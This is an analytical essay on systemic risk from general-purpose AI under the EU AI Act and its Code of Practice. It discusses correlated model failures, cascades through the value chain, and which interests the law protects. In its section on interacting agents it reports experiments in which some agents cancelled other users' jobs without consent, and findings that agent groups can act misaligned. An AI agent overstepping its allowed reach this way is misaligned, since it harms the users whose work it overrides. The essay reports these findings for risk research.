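Suppose ten banks each use an AI model to detect fraud, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the banks use ten different models whose failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If they all use the same model, and whatever makes it fail affects every bank, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases. An inspector who tests each bank's model separately will find a 1% failure rate at every bank in both cases, and so cannot tell them apart.

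With the shared model, at least one bank has a failure on 1% of days, compared with 9.6% of days with independent models. But the shared model fails at all ten banks at once, which leaves customers without the nine alternatives they would have if only their own bank had a failure.

Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared failures, and even a small overlap greatly raises the chance that all the models fail together. If 0.01 percentage points of each model's 1% failure rate come from a flaw that all ten models share, the chance of a joint failure is about one in 10,000. That is 10^16 times the chance for independent models, although each model still fails 1% of the time.

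The example exaggerates how easily a shared model fails for all its users at once. That happens only if the cause reaches all of them, as an outage would. A model that misjudges 1% of payments will usually misjudge different payments at different banks. Sharing a model is therefore most dangerous when its users face the same event or ask it the same question.

### Supervising one bank or the whole system

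Financial supervisors have faced this problem for decades. Microprudential supervision checks whether each bank is sound, while macroprudential supervision concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole. The two can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. For example, each of the ten banks might hire an outside firm to check payments by hand if its model fails, and each would pass its own inspection. But if all ten had hired the same firm, and it had enough staff for only two banks, the arrangement would fail when they all needed it. A supervisor would have to compare the banks' contracts to notice the problem.

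*The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires, 2024) applies this distinction to the draft AI Act as it stood in February 2023. It explains that shocks can spread through links between financial institutions or hit several institutions that depend on the same source of risk. AI can make both more likely, because financial firms buy it from a few large technology companies that may be hard to replace. A cyberattack on one supplier could cut off service to many firms at once.

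Financial authorities were poorly equipped to deal with this. According to Keller and colleagues, they lacked complete data on which firms relied on which suppliers. In practice, they also applied the label "systemically important" almost exclusively to traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The draft Act did not fill the gap, because its category of "high-risk" AI left out risks to the financial system.

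The later Article 3(65) has changed this only in part. A model from a major supplier can now receive a special legal status, but that status depends mainly on the model's capabilities, not on how many banks rely on it. The number of business users, a criterion in Annex XIII, is closer to a system-wide measure, though it counts every business equally, whether it is a florist or a bank.

Economists now pay more attention to these connections. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note from the European finance research network SUERF, lists five features of AI that could amplify financial risks: concentration among suppliers, uniform models, difficulty in monitoring, excessive trust, and speed.

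### Four levels of risk

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations rely on one model or platform | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models fail together because of similar data or designs, or because they interact | Trading models react alike and make a market panic worse |
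| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, the AI model on the social network X, produces sexual images of people without their consent |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing repeats past bias in where police go |

The ten banks that use one model are an example of the first level, and ten banks whose different models share a flaw are an example of the second. Even at the first level, the danger depends partly on how widely the model is used. Hacker and colleagues attribute it to "pervasive adoption", so the same model would pose no systemic risk if only one small firm used it.

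Testing a model before release is still useful at every level, because the provider can often fix a fault for everyone. But these tests do not show how a platform's algorithms will spread sexual images, or whether a police force will treat a model's output as a suggestion or an order.

Only some harms at these levels are systemic. Hacker and colleagues consider a harm's scale, whether it damages a group or institution beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is reversible, and how far complex connections make it unpredictable. They mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. The error was terrible for him, but it would not count as systemic if such cases were exceptional. The harm would be systemic if false statements became so common that courts and voters could no longer rely on shared facts.

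### Three readings of "specific"

The Act covers a narrower set of harms because a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues discuss three possible meanings of this phrase.

If "risk" refers to a whole category, such as help with cyberattacks or disinformation, then neither of these risks would be specific to the most advanced models, because older models already pose both. The definition would then exclude many of the dangers it seems meant to cover.

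The phrase could instead refer to the level of risk. A risk would then qualify if its combination of probability and severity were significantly higher with the most advanced models. Say an older model gives an attacker a one-in-1,000 chance of doing €10 million of damage to a hospital's network, and a new model raises the chance to one in 100. The average loss rises from €10,000 to €100,000, so the risk would be specific to the new model's capabilities. If both models gave the attacker a one-in-100 chance, the risk would not be specific to the new model's capabilities, even though the hospital would face the same danger.

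The broadest reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if older models have them too. Fluent writing is one such capability, so discrimination and false statements would easily qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which defines risk by probability and severity, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with capabilities. The broadest reading fits poorly with the rest of the law. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. In its guidelines, the Commission also assumes that only the most advanced models have these capabilities.

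This is probably the right interpretation of the text, but it leads to some strange results. Hacker and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 produced false information 40% of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 29% of the time. Because the rate fell, false statements are hard to fit into the definition, unless advanced models make them so convincing that they do more harm overall. The evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size is mixed, but Hacker and colleagues still count large-scale discrimination as systemic, partly because people use advanced models in more areas and trust them more. This argument is weaker than their others because an older model with as many users could do just as much harm, so the extra danger comes from wide use rather than the model's capabilities.

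The ten banks' joint failure would not qualify either, because an outdated model shared by all ten could fail in the same way. It might qualify if more capable models were more likely to fail together.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different suppliers will protect the banks only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

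Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would make some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But when someone uses one model to check another, a shared error is just as harmful if the wrong answer was a tempting one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. But a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which scored 90.5%.

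Averaging numerical estimates has similar limits. Suppose N models make errors of equal variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors vary), and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding more models shrinks the first term but not the second. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the second term a risk floor.

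*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an idea of how high this floor can be. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, averaging three such forecasts reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% for three independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact figure may be different for current models.

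Ross and colleagues also found that correlation rises with capability. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs of more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. This result alone is weak evidence, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The link with capability is more convincing because Kim and colleagues also found it in much larger datasets.

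If advanced models are more likely to fail together, the Act's defenders could argue that the risk of joint failure is specific to those models' capabilities after all. But better models also fail less often. Two older models that each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, fail together 1% of the time. So do two newer models that each fail only 1% of the time but always together. The overall danger rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the drop in failure rates. Because the correlation is a relation between models, a provider could measure it only by comparing its model with its competitors'.

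### When similar behaviour helps

Models that act alike do not always cause harm. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of them with language models. The price followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew.

They then gave every model the same misleading commentary, according to which the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders did. The models now all made the same mistake, though they were no less capable than before. Each simulated market used one family of models, so the experiment does not show whether mixing families would have kept the price closer to the true value.

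Researchers also disagree about shared models in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms relied on one ranking, 75% would get none.

Those figures may overstate the danger of a single model, because some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable and an interview doesn't always lead to a job. In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be rejected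 everywhere. They also warn against a quick analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Their doubts carry some weight because Raghavan co-wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of shared algorithms.

### Harm from interacting agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a separate agent for each user across 77 scenarios. The separate agents could usually send one another messages. Both arrangements used the same models, so differences in the results came from how the researchers organised the work.

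In one environment, between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

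In another environment, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent booked the patient in time and rebooked the person who lost the slot in 93% of cases, while a team of GPT-5.6-sol agents did both in 57%. The gap almost disappeared when all the facts arrived in one call. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another directly, though they could still read shared patient notes.

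The results also depended on the model. In the budget environment, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. A provider could therefore find and reduce some of these problems by testing its model in groups.

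*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) isolates the effect of coordination even more clearly. Each agent had to get a job done on one of two servers. In the final round of one test, nine jobs remained. Server A could complete six and server B two, so the group could finish eight. After the researchers shared proof that A was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in every one of 24 runs. Six jobs succeeded, three failed, and B went unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed if it had switched to B.

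The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. Sometimes all members of a group received the same number, and sometimes each received a different one. With two of the models, different numbers spread the agents across the servers and increased the work completed, although the agents chose each server about as often overall.

For example, an agent might choose A when it sees any number from one to seven, and B when it sees eight or nine. If nine such agents all see the same number, they all go to A and finish six jobs, or all go to B and finish two. If each sees a different number from one to nine, seven go to A and two to B, and they finish eight. A test of one agent would give the same result whether the agents see the same number or different ones, just as it would for the ten banks.

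Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained to behave well individually can still act in misaligned ways as a group.

### From simulations to deployed systems

These experiments show that certain mechanisms can cause harm, but not how often they do so outside the laboratory. The researchers chose conditions in which problems were likely. Paliskara and colleagues gave users requests that could not all succeed, and Ross and colleagues fed every trader the same false information. In real organisations, people may notice a problem and intervene, but they may also make it worse, for instance by copying one another or trusting a model they should have checked.

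The stakes were mostly small too. A missed appointment can be serious for a patient, but none of these studies measured the failure of a health service or a financial system. Darius and colleagues discuss larger dangers, such as AI agents that trade electricity and follow one another's decisions until the market becomes unstable. They identify these dangers by constructing scenarios and do not estimate how probable they are.

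The 2010 Flash Crash offers some evidence from real markets that automated systems can fail together. Shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and Ross and colleagues attribute the crash to trading algorithms with similar rules. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models, so the crash does not show that today's models would fail together.

Better evidence would require data on how models' errors correlate and on who depends on which model. Comparing errors is fairly easy, and Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards already hold the models' answers needed to do it. Ross and colleagues propose that authorities audit these correlations as well as individual models. Data on who depends on which model, which the Act's drafters lacked in 2023, are much harder to collect. Without them, an authority could know that two models fail together but not whether this would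 harm anyone.

### When one failure is enough

Some catastrophes could arise from the use of a single model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that with AI's help, one motivated person might do what previously required a team of experts, such as developing a biological weapon. The resulting epidemic could overwhelm hospitals and stop trade across the world. They classify this as misuse and reserve the word "systemic" for harms that emerge from collective dynamics, but they admit that the categories overlap. The OECD's 2003 definition would cover such an attack because it defines systemic risk by what the risk damages.

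Correlation between failures makes this kind of harm less likely, whereas it made the failure of all ten banks more likely. If an attacker needs decisive help from only one of ten models, and each has a 1% chance of giving it, the chance that at least one helps is 9.6% when their failures are independent and 1% when they all fail together. However the failures are related, the chance cannot exceed 10%, the sum of the individual probabilities, so tests of single models give a regulator a useful upper limit. When the harm requires all ten to fail, a regulator can conclude from the same tests only that its probability is between zero and 1%, which for the ten banks could mean either a negligible risk or a serious one.

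The Act's focus on single models makes sense for dangers such as biological weapons, and the Code of Practice deals mostly with such risks. But the size of a disaster depends on more than the model that starts it. How far an epidemic spreads, for example, also depends on vaccines, travel and the number of hospital beds.

Cyberattacks are a mixed case. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in a program that stores patient records, the attack could paralyse the whole health service in a country where every hospital uses that program. Most hospitals could keep treating patients, and take in some from the affected hospitals, in a country where hospitals use five different programs. A test of how well the model finds such flaws would give the same result for both countries.

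## Whether spread through the value chain is a cascade

A test of one model cannot show how far harm will spread, but Article 3(65) requires that the effects of a systemic risk be ones "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the sequence of firms from the model's provider to its users. A risk scholar might read this as a cascade, in which one part's failure causes others to fail, but whether it is one depends on what travels along the chain.

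### Three ways for harm to spread

A fault in a model can carry over into the products built on it. For example, a bank and a hospital whose software runs on the same model can suffer the same error without having any dealings with each other.

Harm can also reach many people through a single product, without a second company or a second failure. If a chatbot with 50 million users gives one in 10,000 of them a wrong answer about a medicine, it misleads 5,000 people.

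In a cascade, one failure causes a different one. Suppose a bank's payment system stops, so a drug wholesaler cannot pay its suppliers and a hospital runs short of insulin. This can happen even if the hospital does not use the bank's AI model, or any AI at all, just as hospitals far from Hurricane Maria faced a shortage of intravenous bags.

A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 organisations use a faulty model and all of them fail. If nobody else depends on them, the total stays at 100. If each failure causes half a further failure on average, the total is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200. In general, N initial failures that each cause r more produce a total of N/(1 − r), provided that r is below 1. With r = 0.9, the total is 1,000. The formula is crude, because real organisations differ in how many others depend on them, but it shows that the same fault in the same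 model can cause five times as many failures when r is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Although a provider can count its customers, it cannot find r by testing its model.

### What the clause covers

The wording fits copying best. Hacker and colleagues read it as describing "vertical" diffusion from a model into the services and applications that firms build with that model. They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which they say concerns "horizontal" spread among a platform's users. Harm to many people through one chatbot probably also counts as spread through the value chain, since users are the last link in it.

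Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the French group Chair AI Regulation, reads the clause more broadly in a 2025 paper. According to the group's summary, *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, he assesses propagation by whether a risk that starts in one application or sector could cause harm "across interconnected systems", which would include cascades.

The two readings differ for a model with a single important customer. Suppose only a power-grid operator uses the model, and an error in the model's output blacks out a region. The fault has reached only one company, so on the narrow reading nothing has spread at scale along the value chain. On the broad reading, the blackout counts as spread.

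The narrow reading is more likely to be right, although there are some good arguments for the broad one. Article 3(65) refers to effects that spread, not to faults, and Recital 110 includes a chain reaction among its examples. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives "stakeholders likely to be affected by the model" as an example of actors along the AI value chain. A hospital that lost power would be such a stakeholder. But if everyone a model harms belongs to its value chain, the words "across the value chain" exclude almost nothing. Under the narrow reading, a cascade can add to a risk that already spreads through products, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

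The Act leaves it unclear whether the clause also applies to an impact that arises through reach. The Code resolves this by requiring that the impact on the EU market be able to spread, however it arises.

Some harm to society involves no fault. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) examines damage that crosses sectors and grows through feedback, mainly because of how people build AI into the economy. One mechanism is the rebound effect. If AI halves the fuel needed for each delivery and firms respond by making three times as many deliveries, they burn 50% more fuel. The model works as its provider intended, so a search for faults that pass down the value chain would miss this harm.

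### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1 of the Code separates three "essential" characteristics of systemic risks from six "contributing" ones:

| Characteristic | Kind | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | As in Article 3(65) |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | As in Article 3(65) |
| Spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | As in Article 3(65) |
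| Dependence on capability | Contributing | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may first appear at the frontier |
| Dependence on reach | Contributing | The risk grows as the model's reach increases |
| High velocity | Contributing | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions |
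| Difficulty of reversal | Contributing | The damage is permanent or very costly to repair |
| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

Under Measure 2.1, a provider that follows the Code decides which risks to assess in three steps. It first lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then analyses their nature, using the characteristics in the table, and their sources, such as the model's abilities and tendencies. Finally, it decides which are systemic.

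The three essential characteristics come from the Act's definition, so a risk that lacks one of them should not count as systemic. The Code attaches no separate duty to any of the contributing characteristics, gives them no weights, and does not specify how many a risk must have. A provider has to consider whether a risk could cascade, but may still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

A provider might consider two possible harms, bad tax advice and errors in software that controls water treatment. The tax errors would emerge slowly, and people could correct most of them. The water errors could close hospitals within a day. If both risks have the three essential characteristics, the provider has more reason to select the water treatment risk. If neither risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, the provider can leave out both, regardless of how many hospitals the water errors could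 close.

Dependence on capability adds little to this analysis because, on Hacker and colleagues' reading of "specific", any risk with the first essential characteristic already grows with capability. The possibility of a cascade does add information, so it is odd that the Code gives the two the same status.

### How the wording changed

The drafters began with a neutral description of how events might unfold: in a straight line, through feedback loops, in combination or as a chain reaction. They then turned cascades into a reason for treating a risk as systemic. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) differ from the final version in several ways:

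| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades | Events that "may permeate multiple layers of systems or of society" | Harm that may do the same | A risk that "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions" |
| Status of cascades | One of several considerations | One of six features of systemic risk | One of six contributing characteristics |
| Spread along the value chain | Not a separate consideration | Not a separate feature | Essential characteristic |
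| Reliance on a few models | Listed as a possible single point of failure | Not listed | Not listed |
| Discrimination | One of five risks every provider must treat as systemic | Example of another possible risk | Example of another possible risk |

The second and third drafts quoted Article 3(65) in full but left its value-chain clause out of their lists of features. The final Code restored the clause as an essential feature and made cascades only a contributing one. This brought the Code closer to the Act, but it also meant that a cascading risk no longer qualified unless it spread through the value chain.

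The second draft addressed shared dependence more directly. Among the additional risks for providers to consider, it listed harm from a malfunctioning model and the "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on only a few models. The final list is more general and covers major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. A provider could still include a shared failure under those headings, but would have to think of it unprompted. The final list also replaced the third draft's example of the stability of the financial system with the vaguer "economic security".

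The drafters explained some of these changes in the third draft, where they said they had focused the list of selected risks on those specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act, or laws on data protection, platforms and competition, could deal with them better. This is reasonable for discrimination by a hiring tool, which the Act's rules on high-risk systems cover. It is less convincing for a failure that passes from one sector to another, since a law that governs each product separately may miss the connection. Carey raises a related concern that the systems in which a model's risks cause harm may escape close oversight if they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

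The second draft also gave preference to risks that a provider could meaningfully assess. The third dropped this as a formal criterion because such practical considerations might change. But this preference probably helps explain the emphasis on single models, which providers can test.

### The four named risks

Every provider that follows the Code must treat four risks as systemic, whatever its own analysis concludes:

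- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, including help that makes attacks much easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

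These definitions mostly describe how harm begins. A biological attack could start an epidemic and a cyberattack could start a blackout, but the provider assesses both risks whether or not the harm would cascade. The drafters considered cascades, along with the other characteristics and international practice, when they chose the list. But a provider cannot remove cyber offence from it by showing that an attack would stay within one company. Earlier drafts also linked loss of control to "the realisation of other systemic risks". The drafters later removed that phrase from the definition, although the general point remains in the description of cascades.

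A possible cascade can still influence which risks outside the list a provider chooses to examine. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this route will do much for fundamental rights, because it leaves providers unsure whether to examine them, and they expect attention to go to the four listed risks. Karathanasis worries that providers could exploit the vague definition by arguing that a serious risk is not quite systemic. Providers would have an incentive to do so, since every additional risk means more work.

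The Code's list of four risks is shorter than the one in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which found 13 categories in academic writing, from control and security to democracy and irreversible changes to human society. The review recorded what others had written without judging how plausible it was, so the difference doesn't show that the Code omits nine real dangers. But the choice of four may have lasting effects on research. The EU's Joint Research Centre reports that safety benchmarks are emerging for particular categories of systemic risk, including those in the Code. If researchers build tests mainly for the named risks, providers will find the others harder to assess. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on an early draft, the AI company Hugging Face warned that a purely model-level approach could leave better-documented risks with too few resources or unsuitable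 safeguards.

### Cascades after a risk is on the list

A provider can also examine cascades after it has selected a risk. It must write scenarios, model the pathways to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a cyberattack on a power company would also close hospitals, a careful estimate of severity should include the closures. The provider must also gather information that doesn't come from the model. The Code's examples include forecasts, expert interviews and reviews of past incidents, but none involves mapping which organisations depend on one another.

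Cascades have less influence on the decision to release a model. For each named risk, the provider must define tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and it may add risk estimates. Suppose one tier covers models that can break into an industrial control system unaided. New evidence raises the estimated damage from such an attack from €10 million to €1 billion, because more companies have come to depend on the same power supply. The model stays in the same tier because its capabilities have not changed. The provider should still consider the new estimate when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it.

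Published company policies contain little analysis of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of five developers with the Code:

| Developer | Main risks in its 2025 framework | How it traces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous AI research; cyber operations under evaluation | Maps actors, routes of attack and harms |
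| OpenAI | Biological and chemical harm, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Requires a causal pathway to severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Works backwards from catastrophic outcomes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Breaks work on biological and chemical weapons into five critical steps |

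None of the developers compared here describes a method for tracing a failure from one sector into another. Their pathways mostly run from a user or a model to an initial catastrophe. Meta's method could be extended most easily, because an analyst who starts with a national shortage of medicines and works backwards might find that several sectors have to fail first. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, could also cover cascades, since losses on that scale would rarely stay within one company.

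These frameworks are only partial evidence of what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish their full risk models or lists of scenarios. Companies that follow the Code also send reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, and those may contain more. The institute found no public framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

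### A faulty update in hospitals, banks and a power grid

Copying can spread a single software fault to millions of machines. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Most of the disruption came from the same fault occurring in many places, but some of the damage spread further. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had lost track of its crews.

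The CrowdStrike failure did not involve a general-purpose AI model, but the following hypothetical case does. In much of Europe, "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty. Suppose an update causes a model to read it as one and a quarter. Forty hospitals, ten banks and one grid operator use products that run on the model. Each hospital orders one bag of saline instead of 1,250, and the banks pay €1.25 on invoices for €1,250. The grid operator needs 1,250 megawatts of extra power for the evening and books 1.25. Its reserves are already in use, nobody notices the mistake in time, and part of the region loses electricity.

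An analyst who follows the value chain finds 51 organisations with the same fault. The provider can reproduce the error, withdraw the update and warn every customer.

An analyst who looks for cascades starts with the blackout. Suppose it affects 400 organisations, only 30 of which use the model. Water pumps stop, shops cannot take card payments, and hospitals that never bought the software switch to generators. In total, 421 organisations suffer, and 370 of them (88%) do so only because of the grid operator, which is just one of the model's 51 business users. Withdrawing the update corrects the next order for saline but does not restore the power.

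Under the Code, the provider could list this danger in advance as a risk to critical infrastructure. The error reaches three sectors through the value chain, and the blackout would be fast and cascading. But the provider would also have to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It might not be, since an older model could also misread a number.

The answer may depend on how much people trust the model. Suppose an older model misreads one order in 1,000, but a clerk catches 99% of the errors, so one order in 100,000 goes through wrong. A newer model misreads only one in 10,000, so the operator stops checking. One order in 10,000 now goes through wrong, ten times as many as before, even though the model makes fewer errors. The Code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, which gives the provider a reason to consider this effect. The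 provider could still argue that the extra risk came from the operator's decision, not the model's capabilities.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting might well agree. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that view, a provider could reasonably leave the faulty update out of its assessment. But if a criminal used the same model to break into the grid operator's control room, the danger would count as cyber offence and the provider would have to assess it, even if the blackout affected the same 400 organisations.

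## Which systems the AI Act protects

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act lists five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An interest is something that matters to people, whereas a system is a set of connected parts that work as a unit. The Article doesn't name any system whose failure would count, such as the electricity grid that fails when a faulty model update blacks out a region.

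Harm to an interest and failure of a system can occur separately. If millions of people follow a chatbot's poor dietary advice and their blood pressure rises slightly, public health suffers while hospitals work as usual. If every hospital in a country loses its computers for a day, the health system has partly failed, even if staff manage with paper records and no patient is harmed. A provider assessing "systemic" risks to public health needs to know whether to study patients, hospitals or both.

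"Society as a whole" is the vaguest item on the list. Palumbo observes that it makes an apparently closed list open-ended in practice. Renn criticized the OECD's definition for not specifying how many people make up a society or how heavily they must depend on a system, and the same criticism applies here.

Palumbo looks for guidance in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which give the listed interests a constitutional basis. They could also supply interests that the Act leaves out, such as sustainability. But the treaties protect many things that have little to do with systemic risk, so he suggests including an interest only if it relates to a social system. This is sensible, but the treaties, like the Act, don't identify the relevant social systems.

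### Risks from systems and risks to systems

The word "systemic" could describe where a risk comes from or what it threatens. On the first reading, a risk is systemic because it comes from a technological system, such as a large platform or a general-purpose model. It differs from an ordinary risk only in the reach or computing power of the product behind it. On the second reading, a risk is systemic because it could damage a whole system in society, beyond the harm to individuals.

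Suppose recruiters use a model that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified female engineers and 1% of qualified male ones. Someone concerned only with risks from systems would count the wrongful rejections, trace them to the model and try to reduce them. Someone concerned with risks to systems would also examine whether the rejections change the profession over time, for instance by leaving fewer senior women to recruit others.

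Palumbo accepts both readings and gives three reasons for including risks to systems. First, the recitals of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, describe large-scale harm to systems that society needs to function. Second, legislators would have had no reason to create a new category if a risk were systemic just because it came from a system, since anyone assessing an ordinary risk from a system must already consider how it spreads. Third, large platforms and general-purpose models are infrastructure that social systems partly depend on, so they are part of those systems. A search engine, for example, can mislead its users, but it is also part of how the public gets information.

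The evidence from the recitals is the strongest of these, since Recital 110 mentions disrupted critical sectors and chain reactions that could affect a city. The new-category argument assumes that the drafters chose the word "systemic" to add meaning. But the negotiators had settled most of the rules for this tier of models before they named it, and the reference to high-impact capabilities would distinguish the category even without that word. The infrastructure argument is better supported for platforms, which the Commission has described as "de facto public spaces", than for models. Palumbo finds no comprehensive research on models as infrastructure and accepts that other interpretations remain plausible.

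Fundamental rights are the hardest case because they belong to individuals. A provider could try to prevent each violation, or it could try to protect the social conditions people need to exercise their rights. In an election with 10 million votes and a margin of 80,000, a chatbot that persuaded 40,001 of the winner's supporters to switch, about one voter in 250, would reverse the result. Each of them might have read only a slightly slanted answer. A court would be unlikely to treat that as a violation of the person's rights, so a provider that looked only for individual violations might find none.

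Palumbo links the broader approach to distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out opportunities and risks. He does not say when a risk to individual rights becomes systemic, which in his view depends on a political and ethical choice that the EU has yet to make.

### When is a society failing?

Financial supervisors have a clearer idea of what they are protecting. Carey explains that systemic risk in finance refers to endogenous failures, which arise from connections inside the system, as when one bank's collapse ruins the banks that lent to it. General-purpose models can also disrupt connected infrastructure, but many of their risks are exogenous in Carey's terms, meaning that they arise from a model's contact with society. These risks include weaker democratic processes and deeper inequality. Carey considers them speculative and diffuse compared with the well-documented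 financial crisis of 2008.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because Hacker and colleagues note that the shocks behind a financial crisis can also come from outside the financial system. An epidemic, for instance, can bankrupt borrowers and then their banks. Even then, supervisors know which institutions to watch and can recognize failure, because banks cannot repay their depositors and lending stops. There is no comparable sign that civic discourse has failed.

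Michele Loi and co-authors Fabbri and Ferrario developed this objection in a 2025 paper on the DSA, with an appendix on the AI Act. According to Palumbo, they argue that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. Engineers can explain how one failed substation overloads the next. An equivalent theory of society would have to explain how posts on a platform or text from a model lead to the breakdown of, say, democracy. Palumbo argues that without such a theory, companies cannot manage these risks in a consistent way that others can verify.

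Loi and his co-authors also describe a "convergence problem". As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, specialists from different disciplines may each analyse a systemic risk soundly and still reach accounts that cannot be reconciled. Regulators and companies then have no principled basis for choosing among them.

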